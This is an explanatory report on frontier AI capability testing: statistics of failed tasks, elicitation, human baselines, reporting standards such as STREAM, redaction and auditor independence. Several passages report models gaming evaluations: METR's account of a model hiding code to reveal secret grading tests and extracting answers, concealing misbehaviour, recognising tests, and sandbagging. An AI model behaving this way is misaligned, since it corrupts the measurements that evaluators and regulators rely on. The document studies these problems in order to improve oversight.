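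Developers have reason to restrict who reads a pre-training file, because a competitor could learn from it how large the next model will be and how the company plans to train it, and an attacker could learn where the defences are weak. A developer could give the full file to a regulator and publish only the fact that it had done so, though the regulator would then need good security. Companies can also use confidentiality to hide embarrassing findings. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI's November agreement with the evaluator Apollo Research allows OpenAI to request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

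Pre-training assessments are speculative when they forecast capabilities. Forecasts have errors of 18 points on individual tasks, so a regulator who had to approve or refuse a run based on a predicted score would mostly be guessing. But a regulator can check whether a cluster has an internet connection, whether the last model's test results are on file, and whether the developer has specified which findings will make it stop. The case for requiring notice, containment and a written stopping rule before training is therefore much stronger than the case for requiring approval of the model's predicted capabilities. A regulator with some technical staff could also refuse to let a run start until its containment had withstood an attack by the best models available.

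## When is a capability test good evidence?

Once a model exists, a developer can test it instead of forecasting what it will do. Such tests are much better at showing that a model can do something dangerous than at showing that it can't. If a model breaks into a well-defended server once, and someone has checked how it did so, it has the ability. If it fails, the task may have been beyond it, but the tester may also have written a poor prompt, stopped the attempt too early or picked an unusually difficult server. Developers often need tests to show that a model lacks a capability, because they justify a release by arguing that the model falls short of a capability threshold.

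### Four kinds of test

The easiest test to run is a set of questions with known answers, for example on virology or software flaws. A program grades the answers, so a developer can run thousands of questions on every checkpoint. A high score means that the model has knowledge an attacker could use, but it doesn't show that anyone could turn that knowledge into a weapon. A low score can be quite informative, since a model that can't answer basic questions about a laboratory method is unlikely to guide someone through it. But the Frontier Model Forum advises developers to check first whether a low score came from refusals or from the model deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging.

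Automated agent tasks cost more. The model gets tools, such as a command line, and works through many steps in a sealed-off computer environment until it reaches the goal or runs out of time. A pass shows that the model can plan and do the work by itself, provided it solved the task in the intended way. A failure is weaker evidence of inability than it seems, because one broken tool or a tight limit on how much text the model may produce can stop a capable model.

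In expert red-teaming, specialists spend days or weeks trying to get dangerous work out of the model. They can follow up on a promising answer, which a fixed question set doesn't allow. If they succeed, they have shown what the model can do when experts use it, though it is often hard to separate the model's contribution from theirs. A failure shows only that these specialists didn't succeed in the time they had. It is stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability if they were very good and had a month than if they had an afternoon.

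A controlled trial compares people who have the model with people who don't. It is usually the most expensive test, but it measures what the model adds to a person's own efforts, which cheaper tests can only suggest. The model passes if the group that has it does clearly better. It fails if there is no clear difference, which may mean either that the model doesn't help or that the trial was too small to detect the help.

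The Forum describes developers starting with comparisons that take few resources and moving to more intensive tests when those are inconclusive. This is sensible for a model that scores well below an older one already judged safe. It works less well at the frontier, where leading models may all score near the top of an old question set. A new ability, such as operating a computer, can also change how dangerous a model is without improving any score, and the Forum suggests asking subject experts whether such an ability matters.

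### How much does a row of failures prove?

The calculation used earlier for a clean safety record also applies to a model that fails every task in a test.

Worked example 1: no success on 20 tasks. Suppose the tasks are independent and the model's true chance of success on each is p. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which 20 straight failures would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

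A model that fails all 20 tasks in a test could plausibly still have a true success rate of up to about 14%. If its true rate were 5%, it would fail all 20 tasks in 36% of such tests (0.95^20).

Worked example 2: a small chance, repeated. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of success per attempt, and an attacker makes 50 independent attempts. The chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92.

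A model can score zero out of 20 and still give an attacker who keeps trying a 92% chance of success. To be confident that 50 attempts carry at most a 5% chance of success, the tester would have to show that each attempt has at most about a 0.1% chance, which takes roughly 2,900 attempts without a success.

Both examples assume that the task results are independent. If the 20 tasks are really four problems in five wordings each, and the wording makes no difference, the tester has only four independent results and the upper bound rises to about 53%. If a fault in the test software makes every task impossible, the results provide no evidence about the model's capability.

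An average score doesn't show how much repeated attempts would help an attacker. A model that averages 5% might have a 5% chance on every task, or it might always solve one task in 20 and never solve the others. Making fifty attempts at a task instead of one helps an attacker a great deal in the first case but not in the second, where the model either succeeds on the first attempt or never does. Evaluators can distinguish the two cases only by running the same task repeatedly. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues for making such repetition a basic requirement. It reports tests of 14 models, with five runs of each task, in which the same model often got different results under identical conditions.

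A company wouldn't use an AI assistant that succeeds one time in 20, but an attacker may need only one success. How easily an attacker can retry depends on the type of attack. Someone attacking software can make 50 attempts overnight and see at once which one worked, whereas a failed experiment in a biology laboratory may use up weeks of work and a batch of materials. A testing standard should therefore require many more attempts for cyberattack tasks than for laboratory tasks.

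### Getting the most out of the model

Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. A tester may use the model's default settings, while an attacker gives it better tools, lets it reason for longer and retrains it for the job. Testing can also make a model look more capable than it is. If a tester tries 40 prompts on the same questions and reports the best score, part of that score is luck.

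*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists adjusting prompts and settings on the same questions used for the final score as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that includes the United States, Britain and the EU. It recommends dividing the test questions into three sets. The tester explores with two to five questions, adjusts prompts and settings on about 70–80% of the rest, and uses the remaining 20–30% once, for the final score.

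With a benchmark of 100 questions, only 20 to 30 would count toward the final score. That is about the size of the first worked example, so if the model answered none of them correctly, the upper bound on its success rate would still be roughly 10–14%. If it also failed all the tuning questions, the tester could reasonably count those failures, because tuning tends to raise scores. For any other result, the developer must use a larger benchmark or accept a wide margin of error. The International Network notes that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions matters more.

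### Answers the model shouldn't have had

A model can pass a test because the answers were in its training data, which is why OpenAI discounted Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. To prevent this, a tester can write new questions, as OpenAI then did, or keep the questions secret. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. It begins with models that interpret images, so it won't soon provide evidence about weapons or hacking capabilities.

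A model can also find the answers during the test. This happened when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, in June. METR gives models software tasks and estimates a "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. On one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use to grade it. On another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

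METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored these attempts.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given; far beyond the range METR trusts |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative for METR. The upper end of the resulting interval is over five years of full-time work.

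METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, based on other test scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgement is reasonable, but it rests mostly on evidence from outside METR's own test. Someone who saw only the 11.3-hour figure would think Sol's abilities had been measured much better than they were.

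The right way to score cheating depends on what the tester wants to know. Stealing the answer is a failure if the test is meant to show whether a model can complete long software projects, but it is partly a success if the test is meant to show whether the model can find and exploit weaknesses in a computer system. A standard can require the tester to choose a scoring rule in advance and to calculate the results under the alternatives as well, but the three figures can still differ. METR believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so two careful testers could get different cheating rates from the same model.

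### Compared with whom?

A score means little without a human baseline. Solving 10% of a set of hacking problems would be alarming if professionals solve 5%, but unremarkable if students solve 60%. For tests of how much a model helps people, the right baseline is a similar group working without the model.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading chatbots as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The chatbots came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together model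 the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each came from.

The main result was the share of participants who completed a core sequence of three tasks. In the chatbot group 4 of 77 did so (5.2%), against 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to show that chatbots gave no help. The ratio of the chatbot group's rate to the internet group's was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with chatbots cutting the success rate by three quarters, having no effect, or multiplying it by more than two and a half, from 6.6% to about 17%.

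The trial was too small because the work proved much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without chatbots and 40.4% with them. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard approximation, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, or about four times as many participants in all as theirs had, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

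Partial progress was more informative than completion. The chatbot group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In that group, 68.8% succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The internet group's result shows that most novices could learn the technique without a chatbot, so the 68.8% figure alone would overstate how much chatbots help. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that a chatbot multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few participants had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. Most likely, the chatbots helped modestly, and the trial gives some reason to doubt that those models have a very large effect.

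It is unclear how far this result applies to later models. The strongest chatbots in the trial date from the summer of 2025, and the results appeared the following February. Participants had four hours of training in using chatbots, and 40% of the chatbot group never uploaded a picture of their work. This is realistic if the attacker is an ordinary novice, but one with more practice might get more help. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

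The trial also shows why question sets can overstate risk. Leading models already outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory protocols and troubleshooting, yet both groups of novices rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot. Keeping cells alive is easier to learn from video than from text. A developer that relied only on written tests would probably have overestimated the danger from novices in 2025.

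### Which version did they test?

Developers often keep training a model after the first tests, and the version they release may be better at dangerous tasks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has them attempt an attack from start to finish on a simulated computer network. One version of a model completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, and a later version did so in 6 of 10.

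Ten runs are too few to establish that the model became twice as good. The 95% interval for the success rate is about 7–65% for the first version and 26–88% for the second. If both versions had the same true success rate of 45%, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would turn up in about a quarter of such comparisons. The improvement may well be real, since developers train models to improve them, but these runs alone are weak evidence for it.

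The difference between three and six successes matters little for a capability threshold, because the first version had already completed the attack. At a true success rate of 30%, an attacker with ten independent attempts would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. But if the first version had scored zero, a developer might have released the second based on an outdated test. Neither result shows how the model would do against a different network or against defenders who respond.

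The tested version can also perform worse than the released one by accident. The International Network warns that companies serving the same model may compress it, limit how much text it can take in, or introduce software errors. It advises testers to compare their first results with published scores and investigate any large gap.

A developer should therefore test both the final model and a version with as few safeguards as possible. If the ordinary version refuses a request, the tester learns only about the safeguard, not whether the model could have done the task. METR had access to Sol's final version, a "railfree" version, and the model's unedited written reasoning. If the developer later adds tools or trains the model further, it has to decide whether the old results still apply, as it does for partly trained models.

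### Models that recognise a test

Models sometimes detect that they are being tested and may then behave differently, so the result may not hold outside the test even if the tester did everything else properly. A tester can make the tasks more realistic, which removes some of the clues, and search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. But a model may detect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. The International Network describes measuring this kind of detection as an open line of research.

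METR saw a lot of reasoning about the test environment in Sol, along with cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour. It found this somewhat reassuring, because such obvious faults suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse ones. If a future model showed far fewer faults, METR could become more worried, since the model might have learned to hide them. A clean result would then be hard to interpret, and repeating the same test wouldn't help. METR thinks resolving this doubt would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release test doesn't provide.

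### What the EU Code requires of a test

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets its standards for test quality in an appendix. According to the International Network, the appendix requires tests to have internal validity (the result does not come from a fault in the test), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility (someone else can obtain the same result).

*Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, summarises the elicitation standard. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. Their effort must match what likely misusers could manage and how the developer expects people to use the model. Possible methods include more computing power per answer, better tools,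 fine-tuning and better prompts.

A standard that ties testing effort to the developer's threat model is only as demanding as that threat model. A company that says it fears lone amateurs can test with a few good prompts, while one that says it fears a well-funded criminal group has to fine-tune the model and build special tools. A regulator that wants stronger elicitation should therefore begin by questioning the company's choice of attacker. A "state of the art" standard has the advantage of rising as methods improve, but a regulator needs up-to-date expertise to tell whether a company has met it.

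Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that outside evaluators must have relevant academic or professional expertise and follow strict security rules. The developer must give them adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Such access helps evaluators find out why a model failed. Evaluators who have only the public version may struggle to tell a refusal or a broken tool from a real lack of ability.

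Evaluators also need enough time. METR's template for companies that follow the Code has separate sections on qualified evaluation teams and adequate resources. The time needed varies greatly between tests. A question set may take a day, but the biology trial needed eight weeks in the laboratory, plus months to prepare and analyse. Developers are unlikely to hold back each new model for that long. They will therefore mostly use controlled trials to learn about a generation of models, and faster tests to inform decisions about a particular one.

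The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* also requires companies to run "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout a model's life, which need not meet the appendix's standards. This makes frequent testing more practical. But companies use the results to help decide whether to make a deeper assessment, so a weak light test can delay that assessment. Whatever the light tests show, the company must complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market.

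### NIST's draft guidance

NIST's guidance is voluntary. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a draft, AI 800-2, for comment until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes three stages: choosing an objective and a suitable benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results.

At the first stage, the tester specifies what it wants to measure and whether the benchmark measures it directly or by proxy. At the second, it designs the procedure so that results are comparable between models and relevant to real use. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST regards giving a model internet access as a particularly consequential choice, because the model may look up the answers. At the third stage, testers should give confidence intervals or standard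 errors and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers. A separate NIST publication, AI 800-3, gives statistical methods for this step. NIST demonstrated them on 22 models and found that in many cases they measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

Following the draft wouldn't be enough to satisfy the Code. The draft explains how to run a sound benchmark, but it doesn't require a developer to run one or to hire a qualified evaluator. It also covers only automated tests, which NIST considers less suitable when the task is subjective or involves people. The International Network's guidance similarly leaves out expert assessments and trials with people. The most detailed official advice therefore covers the cheaper tests, although the decision to release a powerful model may well depend on the others.

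NIST's broader August 2026 draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, notes that requirements and methods vary significantly between fields, and that many parts of an evaluation have to suit the particular application. This also applies to dangerous capabilities, since a developer can learn very little about a model's pathogen-related capabilities from a good test of its hacking ability.

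### What can a standard fix now?

A regulator could require a remedy today for most of the faults described above. The table lists each remedy with the doubt that would remain after a developer followed it.

| Problem | What a standard can require now | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Tools, fine-tuning and attempts that match a stated attacker; separate questions for tuning and for the final score | Whether a better method would get more out of the model |
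| Few tasks | A minimum number of varied tasks and repeated runs, with an interval for the result | Whether the tasks resemble the real danger |
| Answers seen in training | Secret or newly written questions; no internet access unless the task needs it | Whether similar material taught the model the answer |
| No human baseline | A control group, or scores from people of stated skill | How people outside the trial would use the model |
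| A different version | Tests of the final model and of one with minimal safeguards | What later tools or training will add |
| Test recognition | Realistic tasks and a search of the model's reasoning | Whether a model that wrote nothing had noticed |

A statute shouldn't fix the numbers in the middle column, since a suitable number of attempts for a hacking test would be absurd for a laboratory trial. But a regulator could set them for each danger and revise them every year. It could also require developers to write down, before the test begins, their scoring rules and the result that would count as crossing a threshold. This is called preregistration, and the International Network considers it good practice for AI tests. Preregistration would make it harder for a developer to justify discounting an awkward result.

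The items in the right-hand column need research. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) said that AI lacked a rigorous science of evaluation, and therefore advised policymakers to use a broad range of evidence. Testing has improved since then, but METR's three estimates for one model suggest that it still largely lacks rigor for the longest tasks.

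### How can a developer show that a capability is absent?

No test proves that a model lacks an ability under every prompt, tool and form of training. A developer has to infer from the model's failures that the ability is absent, and each of the usual arguments for this relies on an assumption that the test doesn't check.

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it scores below an older model that proved safe. This assumes that lower scores mean less danger, and it cannot support the release of a model that is better than all the earlier ones. A developer can also argue that the model lacks a skill that every attacker would need, but this relies on experts to know which skills are obstacles. Experts in the biology trial expected growing human cells to be difficult without a teacher, but more than half of the internet group managed it. In a companion forecasting study, experts and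 skilled forecasters predicted that 27% of the chatbot group would complete the core sequence, about five times the actual share. Because the predictions were wrong in both directions, a claim that one missing skill will stop attackers needs its own evidence.

A developer can instead simulate the attack and show that the model gives no statistically significant help. This is far too easy with a small trial, because the fewer the participants, the less likely a significant result is. A better standard would require the developer to state in advance how much help would be unacceptable, then show that the whole interval estimate lies below that level. If the limit were a doubling of the success rate, the biology trial would have failed this standard, because its interval reached 2.62 times.

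The most useful evidence that a model lacks a capability is how far it falls short of the threshold. Suppose an attack has 20 steps. A model that gets stuck on the second step, even with hints and good tools, would need a very large improvement to complete the attack, and better prompts probably wouldn't be enough. A model that reaches step 18 may need only one new tool to finish. Scoring by steps therefore lets a developer claim with some confidence that a model far below the threshold lacks the capability, and see when that claim is becoming unsafe.

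That margin shrinks as models improve. Developers will often be unable to show that the most capable models lack a dangerous capability, as OpenAI was with Astra. They then have to treat the capability as present and base the case for release on their safeguards.

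## What should the written record contain, and who should check it?

Outsiders can judge a developer's testing only by what it wrote down. The record should let someone who wasn't there reconstruct what the company knew, when it knew it and why it went ahead, though that reader may still think the decision was wrong. Published model reports fall well short of this, partly because some of the detail would help attackers or competitors. Someone therefore has to read a fuller version on the public's behalf, and an experiment in pollution control suggests that the company shouldn't choose and pay that person.

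### A minimum record

For each test that a developer relies on, the record needs eleven items:

- the exact version of the model, and how it differs from the released version;
- the danger considered, including who might cause the harm and how;
- the threshold, and the date on which the company fixed it;
- the test method, including the number of tasks and how testers graded them;
- the elicitation effort, meaning prompts, tools, extra training, attempts and staff time;
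- the results, with their uncertainty;
- related tests that failed or that the company abandoned;
- deviations from the test plan;
- dissent, with the reasons for it and the company's response;
- the person who made the decision;
- the dates of the test, the decision and the release.

A company has more reason to leave out abandoned tests than to hide how many tasks a test contained, and leaving them out can change the meaning of the results it reports. Suppose a model is exactly at a capability threshold, so that any one test has an even chance of scoring below it. A developer that runs three independent tests and reports only the lowest score will report one below the threshold 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5^3). That score would be accurate, but it would mislead a reader who didn't know about the other two tests.

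Readers can't notice that a test is missing if they never knew about it. A developer can partly solve this by sending an outsider its list of planned tests before running any, so that a missing result is obvious. Automatic logs of every test run on the developer's computers would also reveal tests that weren't on the list.

The name and the dates are mainly useful if something goes wrong. An investigator can ask the person who approved the release what she had read, and can check from the dates whether she had time to read it.

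### Two entries for one test

The two entries below are invented. They describe the same test, of whether a model can break into a simulated company network.

> **Entry A.** We tested a recent version of the model on a demanding set of network attacks, with extensive elicitation. It solved 12.5% of the tasks, well below our level of concern. Our safety team reviewed the results and supported release.

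> **Entry B.** The testers assessed the May 2 checkpoint; the released version had ten more days of training. The danger considered was that a criminal with ordinary hacking skills would use the model to attack a mid-sized company. The threshold, fixed on April 10, was solving at least 20% of tasks at least once. The test had 42 tasks, graded by a program. The testers spent 60 staff hours on elicitation, using standard tools and three prompts but no fine-tuning. They abandoned two tasks because the test software crashed, and they gave the model four attempts per task instead of ten to meet the launch date. The model solved 5 of the remaining 40 tasks (12.5%; 95% interval 4–27%). One of the five testers wanted to treat the threshold as crossed because of the missing attempts, but J. Moreno, the head of safety, disagreed and decided on May 9 that it had not been crossed. The company released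 the model on May 20.

A reader of Entry A can only trust or distrust the company, while a reader of Entry B can find the weak points in a few minutes. The interval extends above the 20% threshold, so the test doesn't rule out that the model crossed it. The shortened test also made success less likely. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt will solve it at least once in ten attempts 65% of the time, but in four attempts only 34% of the time. The crashed tasks don't matter much, because even if the model had solved both, its score would have been 7 out of 42, or about 17%, still below the threshold.

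Entry B makes the company look worse, although the test was the same. That is a good reason to require these items by law, since a company that volunteers them will look worse than one that doesn't. Entry B also points to an inexpensive remedy, running the six missing attempts on the final model before release.

### STREAM, a reporting standard for biology and chemistry

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard that covers most of this list. They developed it with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Version 1 applies to benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, and they warn that it isn't sufficient for red-teaming or for trials with people.

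STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups: relevance to a threat, construction and grading of the test, elicitation, results, comparison with a baseline, and interpretation. Each criterion has a minimum version, worth half a point, and a fuller version, worth one point. For elicitation, a developer earns half a point by listing how it prompted the model, how it sampled answers and which tools it supplied. The full point requires much more detail, including limits on time or text and a description of any fine-tuning data. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion.

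The table compares the minimum record with STREAM and suggests what a company could reasonably leave out of a public version.

| Item | What STREAM requires | What the public version could omit |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Versions tested, and how they differ from the released one | Nothing |
| Danger | Type of attacker, method and capability of concern | Specific pathogens or targets |
| Threshold | Score ranges that would indicate danger or safety, and whether the company set them beforehand | Nothing |
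| Test method | Number and type of questions, grading, one example | Most questions, and dangerous details |
| Elicitation | Prompts, tools, sampling and resource limits | Techniques that would help attackers or competitors |
| Results | Scores, uncertainty and number of runs | Dangerous answers |
| Abandoned tests | No complete list | Dangerous details, but not the test's existence |
| Deviations | Changes to a benchmark's usual method | Trade secrets |
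| Dissent | Notable disagreements and how the company handled them | Names |
| Person who decided | Not required | The name, but not the position |
| Dates | Rough time for interpreting results before release | Nothing |

STREAM has two significant gaps. It grades each reported test separately, so a developer could earn full marks for all of them without mentioning a test it abandoned. A developer could also describe a disagreement among its staff without identifying who settled it.

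STREAM goes further than the minimum record in other respects. It requires an example question and either a comparison with human performance or a reason for not having one. The example and the comparison would help an outsider interpret a score. STREAM also requires a forecast of how much better the model may perform over the next three to six months as people find new ways to use it. The forecast is useful for planning, but a reader can reconstruct the decision without it.

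McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, not of the test. A developer that fully and honestly reports a poor test satisfies the standard, and a reader can then tell that the test was poor.

### How do published model reports score?

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to three model reports from spring 2025 that were among the most detailed available at the time. The denominators below differ because some criteria don't apply to every test.

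| Model report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | Questions on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI's o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Its best-documented test | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-documented test | 5 of 19 |

The companies left out different things. Of the 23 criteria in the overall comparison, 16 were each partly met by at least one report, so each company could improve considerably by copying the others. None of the three gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or a concrete statement of which results would have changed its conclusion. The last omission matters most for a process duty, because without that statement an outsider can't tell whether any result would have stopped the release.

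Some omissions made a model look less capable. OpenAI's report gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59%, on a version of a virology troubleshooting test in which the model picks one answer from a list. When the test's creators ran the harder version they recommend, in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format but not how it might affect the result. The creators published their recommendation only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI is unlikely to have chosen the easier version deliberately.

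Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. The virology comparison was uneven because the humans had taken the harder version of the test.

Reed and colleagues also helped write STREAM, so they were grading reports against their own standard, which didn't exist when the companies wrote the reports. They sent their judgements to the companies for comment before finalising them. They graded only three reports, all from one season, and their impression is that reports have become more detailed over time.

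*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used different criteria and reported higher scores. It rated the documentation of 50 models on 23 topics, with extra weight for safety. Some leading companies, including xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, reached about 80%, while most providers were below 60%. The evaluation cost less than $3, which makes this kind of check a cheap way to find missing sections across many companies. STREAM is better for checking whether a section contains enough detail to judge the test, which is probably why its scores are lower.

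Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight companies and records details that a single percentage would leave out. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, Anthropic ran its final safety tests on the version it released but had no tests for chemical weapons.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) extends the scoring to evidence about whether monitors can rely on a model's written reasoning. It marks disclosures by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as full, partial or not reported on five indicators, based on each company's most recent model reports and published research. OpenAI's report for GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first standard model report to include a measure of how much this reasoning helps monitors.

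*Silent Updates* (2026) covers what companies disclose after release, when a model can change without a new report. It cautions that a low score shows a lack of public evidence, not misconduct, which applies to all these scorecards. The missing item may be in the company's files, and someone with access would have to check.

A standard format would make that search easier. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) distinguishes the information needed to rerun a test from a complete account of it, which also includes the test's purpose, intended uses and known limits. The cards show which fields are empty and flag when two reports give clearly different scores for the same model on the same benchmark, but they assign no grades. A regulator could adopt a similar form and require a reason for every empty field.

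### A public summary and a full version

Publishing the full record would be unwise. A question about how to modify a pathogen may be dangerous, and a model's best answer even more so. A list of the prompts that got past a model's safeguards would help attackers. Publishing a whole question set would also let future models train on the answers.

Trade secrets are harder to deal with than dangerous information. A biologist can judge whether a passage is dangerous, but only the company knows what a training method is worth to it, and it has an interest in exaggerating. Elicitation details are the most difficult, because the same details may be commercially valuable, useful to attackers and essential for judging a low score.

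The usual recommendation is to write two versions of the record. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend that outsiders receive a summarised or redacted audit report, while the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, receive the full one. The EU already has a similar arrangement, in which the AI Office gets the full model report. For models used internally, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that companies prepare public disclosures by redacting the confidential reports that SB 53 and the RAISE Act already require. This would add little work and make it easier for officials to spot discrepancies between the two versions.

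STREAM does not deduct points for omitting details that should not be published if the developer gives them to an independent organisation, such as a government AI security institute, and includes that organisation's statement about them in the public report. For example, the report could omit the jailbreaks that testers used if an institute confirmed that it had read the full list and that the effort met good practice.

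Redaction needs rules, or companies will use it to hide bad news. A public report should mark each omission where it occurs and give the kind of reason, such as danger or commercial secrecy. Embarrassment should never count as a reason, a principle that OpenAI has accepted in its agreement with Apollo Research. The outsider who reads the full version should confirm that the omitted material doesn't contradict the public conclusion. Claims of commercial secrecy could expire after a year or two, since methods in this field go out of date quickly.

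The paper on internal deployments concedes that the contents of a report may be hard to verify, but argues that companies have only weak incentives to mislead because regulators can later use the written record against them. This argument is fairly persuasive for outright lies, but less so for a test with poor elicitation, which a company can describe truthfully in vague terms. McCaslin and colleagues give examples of companies that concealed what they knew, including Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years while patients continued to take it.

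### Who could check the record?

Four groups could do the checking, with different strengths.

| Checker | Access | Skill | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | Nearly everything, from the start | Usually the best knowledge of the model | Low, since the company controls their pay and careers |
| Auditor hired by the company | Whatever the contract allows | High in specialist areas | Limited, since the company can choose someone else next time |
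| Auditor assigned by the state | Whatever the law guarantees | The same small pool of specialists | Better, if the company can't choose, pay or exclude the auditor |
| Government institute | By agreement or by law; may have secret information about threats | Varies with its budget and ability to recruit | High from companies, less from politicians |

Company staff will always do most of the checking, because they see problems first. An internal team that doesn't report to the launch's managers can catch honest mistakes at low cost. But an outsider cannot tell how freely that team could object, which is one reason to record dissent.

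Hired auditors already do much of the outside work. Brundage and colleagues write that these auditors usually get non-public access through individually negotiated contracts, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of California's new auditing laws, described these contracts as a possible conflict of interest. According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories because they want the companies to keep working with them.

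An evaluator that refuses all payment still faces that pressure, because it needs the company to give it access before the next release. METR published awkward findings about GPT-5.6 Sol, so the pressure doesn't silence every evaluator. It may still affect how an evaluator words a criticism or how hard it pushes for another week of testing, and readers can't detect either effect from the report.

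Some evaluators set their own rules. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, follows a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum along with its own principles, and has published reports separately from the developers. Such rules help, but a company can hire a less scrupulous evaluator instead.

Government institutes don't depend on AI companies for revenue, but they may need the companies' cooperation if they have no legal right of access. A government that wants its national industry to win may also not welcome bad news. Brundage and colleagues argue against relying entirely on governments for the necessary expertise, capacity and speed. Ziosi and colleagues want government bodies to verify what companies disclose, but conclude that California must strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. A small public staff could realistically supervise private auditors and repeat some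 of their work, even if it couldn't test every model itself.

### Levels of assurance

An "audit" can mean anything from an afternoon reading a company's documents to months inside its offices. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish between such audits. Their paper comes from AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside auditing of frontier AI, with co-authors from many other organisations.

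At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe a single system. At level 2, they see more non-public information, take less on trust and consider risks across the company. At level 4, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, which they call the peak of current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

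By this account, even the best audits today can't rule out serious deception by the company. An auditor's report should therefore state the audit's level, what the auditor saw and what the auditor took on trust. It should also state what would make its conclusions expire, such as a major update to the model. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds.

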